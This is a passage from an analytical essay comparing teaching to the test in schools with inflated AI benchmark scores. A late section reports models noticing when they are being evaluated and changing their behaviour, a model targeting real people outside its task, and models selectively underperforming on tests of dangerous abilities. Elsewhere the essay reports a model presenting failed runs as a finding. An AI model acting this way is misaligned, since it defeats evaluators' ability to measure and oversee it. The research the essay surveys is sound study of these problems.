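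An audit test would not have detected the harm. In schools trying to earn a Recognized rating, weak pupils did not score higher in tenth-grade mathematics, so there was no gain to check against NAEP. The schools could instead inflate their pass rate by changing which pupils were counted.

The study compares more pressure with less inside one system, so it can't show whether Texas would have been better off without high-stakes exams. There is little other research on the question. Deming and colleagues cite work by Donovan, Figlio and Rush, who found that minimum-competency systems lowered the college performance of high achievers, while more demanding systems improved performance in college mathematics.

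### Teachers who raise scores

A teacher's value-added is their estimated effect on pupils' scores, a measure New York used in its tenure decisions. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school records for more than a million children to tax data. Children who had primary school teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers.

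One year with one teacher has a small effect on each child. An earlier version of the work, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimates that a teacher one SD better in value-added raises earnings at age 28 by about 1 percent. Deming and colleagues estimate a similar earnings gain from pressure to avoid a Low-Performing rating. But small effects add up over a class and a career. Replacing a teacher from the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 for each pupil in a class of 25.

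The main objection is that schools don't assign pupils at random. If a principal gives the most promising children to certain teachers, those teachers will have high value-added and their pupils will earn more later, even if the teachers caused neither. To look for this bias, Chetty and colleagues checked whether parents' characteristics from the tax records, which the value-added estimates had left out, made a difference. They also followed what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. If value-added is a fair measure, the arrival of a strong teacher should raise the whole grade's scores by the predicted amount, whichever pupils end up in the new teacher's room. They found no evidence of bias in either check.

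The economist Jesse Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and found that staff changes tended to coincide with changes in how well prepared the pupils already were, which would undermine the check. Chetty and colleagues replied that such a pattern in earlier scores can arise mechanically, since some of the same results feed into the value-added estimates. Rothstein also found that the long-run estimates varied considerably depending on what researchers adjusted for. The dispute is mostly about how large the effects are and how much of them to credit to teachers.

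A more important limitation for teaching to the test is that the district did not judge its teachers by value-added in the years studied, so they had little reason to try to raise it. The results show that teachers who raised scores with little pressure to do so also did their pupils lasting good, but not that teachers who raise scores under threat of dismissal will do the same. In New York, teachers seeking tenure did less of the work that the city didn't reward.

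### Inflated gains that still do good

A score gain can be inflated and still leave pupils better off. In Texas schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating, weak pupils gained about 0.2 SD on the tenth-grade mathematics exam. If only half of this gain carried over to mathematics as a whole, the scores would overstate how much the pupils had improved, but the pupils would still know 0.1 SD more than they otherwise would have.

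A passing score can also help a pupil who has learned nothing. Texas required pupils to pass exit exams to graduate, so someone who narrowly passed because of exam technique still got a diploma, which improved their chances of college and a job. Higher earnings may therefore partly reflect the diploma rather than learning. In the Texas study, though, the extra mathematics courses seem to explain the earnings better than diplomas do. Weak pupils in schools trying to earn a Recognized rating were, if anything, slightly more likely to graduate, mostly with special-education diplomas, but they earned less.

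Tests can miss benefits as well as exaggerate them. Deming and colleagues cite several children's programmes whose effects on test scores faded or never appeared, even though the pupils did better as adults.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

With AI, researchers don't have to wait ten years, because they can give a model's work to the people who would have to use it. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose automated tests have faults of their own. Maintainers of open-source software projects review every proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark and had them review 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether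 a person or a model had written each change.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so part of any rejection rate comes from reviewers' tastes. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get a corrected rate of 50 percent.

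Even with this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Many others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the failures became less serious, as more of the rejected changes worked and only needed tidying.

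METR also had maintainers review rejected changes for 27 of the tasks, and found only one task where the tests were so strict that acceptable work failed.

Still, progress on the benchmark is inflated only if the 24-point gap has grown over time, and the evidence that it has is weak. If the gap had always been 24 points, every point gained on the tests would have been a point gained with maintainers. The models improved 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

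METR says its results do not establish a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions about style might have fixed many of the rejected changes. All five models are now more than a year old.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI has tried newer models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it met 100 percent of them.

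The failures were easy to see. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that called for judgement.

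Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores run ahead of economic results partly because developers train some models to the benchmark, "like a high school student being taught to the SAT". They give other reasons, including that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. The 65 percent figure doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes.

In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of combined benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

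That standard is unusually demanding, and changes to the set of tasks keep it so. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once a model masters it, the average score will always understate how much of the original work AI can do.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, was more impressed. He tried Fable 5.2 before its release and judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it came close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he also found that it fell well short of people in important parts of many tasks. This is fairly close to Epoch's results, since a model can do most of a job at an expert's level and still produce a graph that nobody can publish.

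### More code, few more releases

If AI makes programmers faster, more software should reach its users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Using data on when each developer used AI tools, they compared those who took up a tool with similar developers, before and after the change. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that write code in conversation with the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

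Much less of this reached the public. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. The gains from conversational agents narrowed in the same way. Kim, writing for IT Brew, reports that the agents increased lines of code by 741 percent, proposed changes by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise.

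Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and publish it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. The standard formula for production with such an elasticity shows how severe that is. If the two kinds of effort carry equal weight, then

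Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is output, A is the work that AI does or speeds up, and H is the work that only people do. The exponent of −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. All three variables start at 1. If A rises by 180 percent to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited A would raise Y to no more than 1.26. With A at 2.8, doubling H would raise Y to 2.27. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the 24 percent rise in Y when only A grows is close to the 30 percent increase in releases.

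The study has gaps, some of which Quartz (2026) lists. It covers public code and app stores but leaves out software that companies write for internal use. Code written today may reach users months later, and agents that work on their own only became widely available in mid-2025. App usage can also understate the value of new apps, because people have limited time to spend on their phones, and even a thousand excellent new apps might mostly take users away from old ones.

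### Weak models or busy people

A shortage of releases could mean that the models' code isn't good enough or that people can't keep up with it. Suppose developers used to submit 10 changes a day to a maintainer who had time to review 13, and AI raises submissions by 180 percent, to 28. If every change is fit to merge, the maintainer now merges 13 a day, 30 percent more than before, and a better model would make no difference.

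Now suppose half of the AI-written changes aren't fit to merge. The maintainer still reviews 13 a day but accepts only six or seven, fewer than before AI arrived. A better model would double the output without extra reviewers. Weak code and scarce reviewers are therefore compatible explanations, since checking poor work uses up reviewers' time.

METR's review and Epoch's tasks come closer to measuring the models' own ability, because reviewers judged each piece of work on its merits and delays in a queue didn't affect the results. Both found real shortcomings. Demirer and colleagues measured the whole process, in which even a perfect model's work could wait weeks for an overworked maintainer, so their result is weak evidence about whether benchmark scores are inflated. A company that buys a model for its high score and sees no increase in finished products may still have bought exactly the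 ability the benchmark measured.

People's own impressions are a poor guide to these results. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR later saw some signs that newer tools did speed people up, but did not consider the evidence reliable.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest case against dismissing benchmark gains as teaching to the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. That score alone might not mean anything outside the benchmark, especially as OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and seen many of its problems. But the announcement also reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

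Other results in the autumn of 2026 were larger. An OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that the written version runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, Linford (2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in three days.

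An open problem has some of the qualities of an ideal audit question. A model cannot have memorised the proof, because nobody had written one, and it cannot succeed by guessing or eliminating options. It also cannot exploit a question writer's preference for tidy answers, since nobody chose the Yang–Mills problem for that reason. Models would not have produced these proofs if their high scores in mathematics had come only from contamination and coaching.

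Whatever went into the systems of 2026, they could solve problems that people had not solved before. Some smaller experiments, taken alone, might suggest that training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. In one, training made Qwen more reliable on contest problems without increasing the number it could solve.

It is much less clear that benchmark-shaped training produced these results. Developers have trained models on enormous numbers of problems with checkable answers, which plausibly taught the models methods that also work on open problems. But over the same period developers also built larger models, gave them more time to reason and connected them to proof checkers. Isolating the effect of the benchmark-shaped data would require training two models of this size that differed only in that data, and no developer has published such an experiment. Some of the systems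 that proved new theorems were also unreleased and had no published benchmark score to compare with the result.

A list of successes is also little evidence of how often these systems succeed. A proof is just as correct if the system failed on a hundred other conjectures first, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next one would want to know about those failures.

Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success at other work either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record score of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, but scored 164 on software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The two models tied on Epoch's office tasks.

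### Tasks that a program can check

Mathematics may be unusual in how closely its real work resembles its tests. A benchmark problem and an open conjecture are both precise statements, and both have an exact way to tell whether an answer is right. Training that rewards correct answers should carry over better to research mathematics than to chart design, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes a chart good.

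Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, generalise this to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object to forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most of the supporting evaluations use tasks where a program can check for success. In their own project, CRUX, they give leading AI agents long, messy tasks. In an early trial, the agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

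This is compatible with the proofs, because a system that proves a famous conjecture starts from a question that mathematicians have already stated and consider important. An agent writing a research paper also has to find a worthwhile question, design a fair experiment and notice when its own set-up has gone wrong, and GPT-6 Astra failed at this in Epoch's experiment.

Narrow preparation could produce such a gap. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's attempts, so developers train most on tasks that are easy to score, much as schools teach most what the state tests. If this explains the gap, the gains on verifiable tasks are real but are weak evidence of ability on other tasks, as with the gains Chicago's pupils made in computation with fractions. However, open-ended work may also just be harder, and human reviewers may apply higher standards than automated scoring does.

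The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Epoch found the gap in autumn 2026, and the rejected papers also suggest it exists, but each covers only one point in time. METR's data covers more than a year of models, but its sign of slower progress under human review is too uncertain to establish whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models, which would show whether performance on open-ended work has stalled or is only improving more slowly.

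## Where machines differ from pupils

Developers may neglect open-ended work because they can't easily score it, much as a school may teach only what the state tests. But models and pupils learn under very different conditions. Some differences should make score inflation milder in models than in schools. Others should make it worse, or easier to confuse with something else.

### Fixed hours and added computing power

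If a class has 150 hours of mathematics in a year and the teacher spends 30 of them on practice papers, 120 are left for everything else. A developer can add practice without cutting other training, because fine-tuning takes little compute and follows a pretraining run that would have gone ahead anyway.

AI training is therefore less likely than schooling to neglect untested material outright. But a score is still inflated if tested skills improve while untested ones stay the same, so extra computing power protects untested skills without making the score much more trustworthy.

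Models can also lose abilities in a way that pupils don't. A model stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters, and fine-tuning adjusts those parameters to fit new examples even if older abilities depend on them. Gemma, for instance, lost most of its skill at programming contests when Cheng and colleagues trained it to imitate solutions to mathematics problems. A pupil who spends a month on quadratic equations may get rusty at French but won't forget most of it. Developers can limit the damage by mixing other subjects into the training.

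These experiments show that fine-tuning can erode other skills, but they used fairly small models and trained them almost entirely on mathematics. Commercial developers train on many subjects at once, so their models may lose less. Developers also have to divide their engineers' time. A team that spends a month building practice tasks for a programming benchmark can't spend that month on medical advice, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided attention applies to AI companies much as it does to teachers.

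### Exact recall

A teacher who gets hold of the test questions still has to make pupils remember the answers, whereas a model can pick them up from web pages without anybody intending it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes an extreme case. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none of the newer ones.

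Memorised questions couldn't explain the pupils' scores in Koretz's 1991 study, but memory seems to explain nearly all of GPT-4's success on the old Codeforces problems. Later models solve plenty of new contest problems, so this case suggests how large the effect can be, not how large it usually is.

Whenever a test's questions are public, exact recall inflates scores more for machines than for pupils. This kind of inflation is also the easiest to remove, because it only takes new questions. Exact recall is desirable in some products, since a lawyer who asks a model for the wording of a statute wants the exact words.

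Evaluators can also allow for memory without replacing the questions, by rating how unusual each one is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales. Most of the scales describe the knowledge or reasoning a question demands, but one, "atypicality", describes how unusual the question is. If a model solved 90 percent of the common questions and 60 percent of unusual ones that demand the same reasoning, familiarity would be a likely cause of the difference. The ratings are only suggestive evidence of this, because a question that looks unusual may still be in the training data.

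### Copies of the same learner

Researchers can't teach the same child both with and without practice papers. The Kenyan trial compared 100 schools instead, but its estimate of how far the gains carried over was still very uncertain. The fine-tuning experiments avoided this problem by comparing copies of the same model.

Researchers can also test earlier versions of the same model. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) questioned 105 saved versions of one OLMo 3 model, from early pretraining to the final model, to see when it learned each of 230 facts. To do the same in a school, a researcher would have to test one child 105 times without the child learning anything from the tests. In other models, Elhelo and colleagues switched off selected parts and checked which answers went wrong.

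Score inflation is much easier to measure in models because they can be copied, though this doesn't change the size of the inflation. The evidence from experiments on copies is strong for small open models but missing for the largest commercial ones, where researchers can't tell from a copy of the finished model what effect benchmark-shaped data had during pretraining.

Copying also affects how many people an inflated score harms. A coached job applicant who turns out not to know statistics lets down one employer, but a company that sells a model with the same weakness passes it on to every customer. Those customers can warn one another, though, because they are all using the same model.

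### Training for hundreds of tasks

A state test covers a small part of a subject, but AI developers train for a huge variety of tasks, as DeepSeek did with its many training environments. If those tasks covered everything people want from a model, teaching to the test would be the same as teaching the whole domain.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this idea in *Ilya Sutskever*, his interview with the AI researcher. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He wanted to explain why models did well on hard evaluations but made baffling mistakes in ordinary work. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

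Sutskever suspected that developers choose training environments with the evaluations in mind, because they want good scores on release day. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student "but even more", because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

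The comparison is persuasive as a guide to reading a score, but it shows little about what practice does to a learner. Someone who reaches the top after 100 hours probably already had more ability, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. The first student's long practice may have done no harm, and without it that student might have been a worse programmer. If two people score 90, and practice contributed 60 points for one and 10 for the other, an employer should expect more from the second in an unfamiliar job. Similar reasoning supports giving every model the same preparation before a test.

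Patel saw two possible remedies. Developers could add more kinds of environment, or they could find a training method that carries over further from each one. To compare them, suppose that people want 10,000 equally important kinds of task, and that a developer trains for 500 of them and gains 20 points on each:

| Kinds of task trained | Transfer share | Average gain over all 10,000 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
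| 500 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

With these numbers, better transfer helps far more than doubling the number of environments. But real demand isn't spread evenly. If the 500 trained kinds of task made up half of all requests, the average gain would be 11 points even at a transfer share of 0.1. A developer who knows what its customers do can therefore cover much of their use by training on a small part of the list.

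The number of benchmarks is a poor measure of this coverage. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to measure, or also require other abilities. A hundred such benchmarks could overlap heavily and share the same gaps.

Sutskever also argued that models generalise much worse than people. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but knows it more deeply. This was an expert's judgement, unsupported by an experiment. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against any claim that heavily drilled models can't go beyond their practice problems. They don't show how far the benefits of such training extend to other fields, where the experiments on Qwen and Gemma produced both gains and losses.

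Models train on a wider range of tasks than pupils drilled for one exam, so their scores should be less inflated. This argument is fairly strong for mathematics and programming, where developers can generate and score almost unlimited practice problems, but weak for work that no program can score.

### What a human score implies

When a law graduate passes the bar exam, employers assume the graduate also has many skills the exam didn't test, because people who pass usually have them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for the same assumption to hold for a model.

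Mancoridis and colleagues start from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku traditionally has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the middle line should have eight will write every haiku wrong in the same way, and a couple of questions will expose the mistake. The researchers call a minimal set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept.

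A keystone, a set of questions written to test whether people understand a concept, is also a valid test of language models if models misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. Otherwise, a model might answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong in some way that no exam writer thought to check.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. They misjudged whether something was an example about 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then correctly said that they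 didn't rhyme.

People who can define the sunk cost fallacy sometimes misjudge examples too, so part of this gap may not be unique to machines. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Whatever the rates are, a human exam needs a separate check for models before anyone interprets a model's score as they would a person's.

A pupil who gets 80 percent on a mathematics contest has probably solved the easy problems and missed some hard ones, but a model with the same score may have missed easy ones too. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8 percent on AIME is little help in predicting whether it will solve a particular problem, even a very easy one. Their method compares the demands of each question with a model's estimated abilities, and it predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives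 they tried.

### Facts tied to a question format

A pupil who can say that Paris is the capital of France will nearly always pick it from a list. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether language models are as consistent by asking about each of 230 facts in six formats, including open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

They predicted that a model that knows a fact in one format, and can handle a second format in general, should also know the fact in the second. They counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts that way. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact did not carry over as predicted. A model more than four times as large did no better, at 50.3 percent.

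A quarter of the facts is a low threshold, so some of these failures may reflect weak command of the format. But the researchers also found signs inside the models that the same fact is stored separately for different formats. In one model, switching off a small set of parts reduced accuracy on a fact in one format by 29 to 89 percent, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 percent.

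Facts that a model first knew in open formats carried over to other formats much more often than facts it first knew in formats such as multiple choice. This is a problem for benchmarks, which often use multiple choice, because picking the right option is weaker evidence that a model can produce the answer unaided. Reasoning in writing before answering helped models recover facts in other formats, so the problem should be smaller for models that routinely do this.

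Pupils depend on formats too, as Koretz's 1991 study found. But their teachers had spent years preparing them for one kind of test, whereas a model may be this inconsistent without any deliberate preparation. Elhelo and colleagues leave open whether the inconsistency comes from the form in which each fact appears in the training data. If it does, benchmark-shaped data could teach a model facts that it can use mainly in benchmarks. Storing a fact several times may also take up capacity that the model could use for something else, but Elhelo and colleagues did not measure this kind of displacement.

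### Low validity mistaken for inflation

Suppose that doctors who score 80 percent on a medical exam handle about 80 percent of routine cases well. Suppose also that a model with no preparation for the exam scores 80 percent but handles only 50 percent of those cases well. The 30-point gap comes from reading the model's score as if it were a doctor's, though it looks like the result of teaching to the test.

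If the next version scores 90 percent and handles 60 percent of the cases, its whole 10-point gain is real, but the gap is still 30 points. If it handles only 52 percent, 8 of those 10 points are inflated. The gap and the inflation need different remedies, because a ban on practice questions would reduce the inflation but not the original 30-point gap.

Psychologists have a test for whether a score means the same thing in two groups, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want AI researchers to adopt. It is called measurement invariance, and it requires that

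F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for someone's answers, ξ for the trait the test measures, g for the person's group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once we know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. If a model and a pupil are equally good at algebra, but the model does better on equations and worse on word problems, the condition fails and their total scores aren't comparable.

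Models answer personality questionnaires much less consistently than people do. These questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am shy", and a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. The correlation between scores on the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models, which tended to agree with both. Such habits accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

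Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some were negatively correlated with that behaviour. This is strong evidence against using human attitude tests on models, but weaker evidence about exams in mathematics or law, where a model gains no marks by agreeing with every statement.

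The way researchers put a question can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. They either read off the probability it assigned to the right word or asked it in words what was likely to come next. Models did worse when they had to interpret a question, and the drop was largest for small or briefly trained models. A developer could therefore see scores rise only because a larger model interprets the question better, and the gain would overstate progress in predicting words.

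### Recognising a test

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Models don't get bored, so in this respect low-stakes audits should be more dependable for models than for pupils. But some models detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently as a result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found that in 96 percent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered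 whether it was being evaluated.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for signs that the model had acted on it by examining its internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might take risks because it expects no real harm.

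Models can also be wrong about what is a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security incident in which an earlier Anthropic model targeted real people unconnected to its task. In simulated repetitions, the model often concluded that such people were part of the evaluation and gave invalid reasons.

There is little reason to think it matters much whether a model recognises a mathematics benchmark as a test. Recognition matters more in tests of conduct, where a model that behaves well only when tested would get an inflated safety score, like a class that behaves well only while the inspector is in the room. Training a model on many artificial tests of good behaviour could conceivably teach it to behave this way.

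Tests for dangerous abilities could understate what a model can do rather than overstate it. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were instructed to score lower on tests of dangerous abilities, and did so while performing as well as usual on harmless ones. The study shows that these models can underperform selectively when instructed, but it is not evidence that they do so unprompted.

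There is now strong evidence that models notice tests, but the evidence on how much this changes their scores is weak. Unlike school inspectors, evaluators can give copies of one model the same task with and without the signs of a test. The difference in results would measure the effect directly, provided that the version without those signs looked like ordinary use.

### When the test is the job

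An applicant for a typing job might have to copy an unfamiliar page for five minutes while someone counts the words and errors. Nobody objects if the applicant has practised for this test, because the job also consists of typing unfamiliar pages quickly and accurately. The page has to be new, or the applicant could practise only that page.

Some AI products can be tested on a random sample of the work they will do. Suppose a company wants a model to read the totals on its suppliers' invoices. It sets aside 1,000 of last month's invoices at random and lets the developer train on any of the others. If the model then reads 950 of the 1,000 correctly, it should get about 95 percent of similar invoices right, give or take 1.4 points. Mancoridis and colleagues note that this kind of prediction doesn't require assuming that the model understands anything. They observe that nobody credited an older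 kind of AI system with understanding vision when it classified X-rays well.

The prediction fails if the test cases differ from the real ones. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed patients who already had a drain. Its performance dropped by over 20 percent when researchers removed the X-rays with drains. A hospital needs to find untreated patients, and the test did not measure how well the model could do that, even though it used real X-rays.

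Preparing a model for a test is therefore legitimate if the test cases are a fresh, representative sample of the work and the scoring rewards what the customer needs. The company would also have to repeat the test when its suppliers changed their invoices. Transcription and the sorting of standard forms can meet these conditions. Software repair meets them only partly, because maintainers can reject code that has passed its tests, as METR found.

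No single test can represent what all users of a general-purpose assistant want. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Eriksson and colleagues quote, remark that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. An average across many subjects can match a particular buyer's needs just as poorly. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 questions on law in MMLU and 303 on chemistry, so a chemical company that chose a model by its overall score would give law almost six times as much weight as chemistry. The company would learn more by testing models on a few hundred problems taken at random from its own laboratories.
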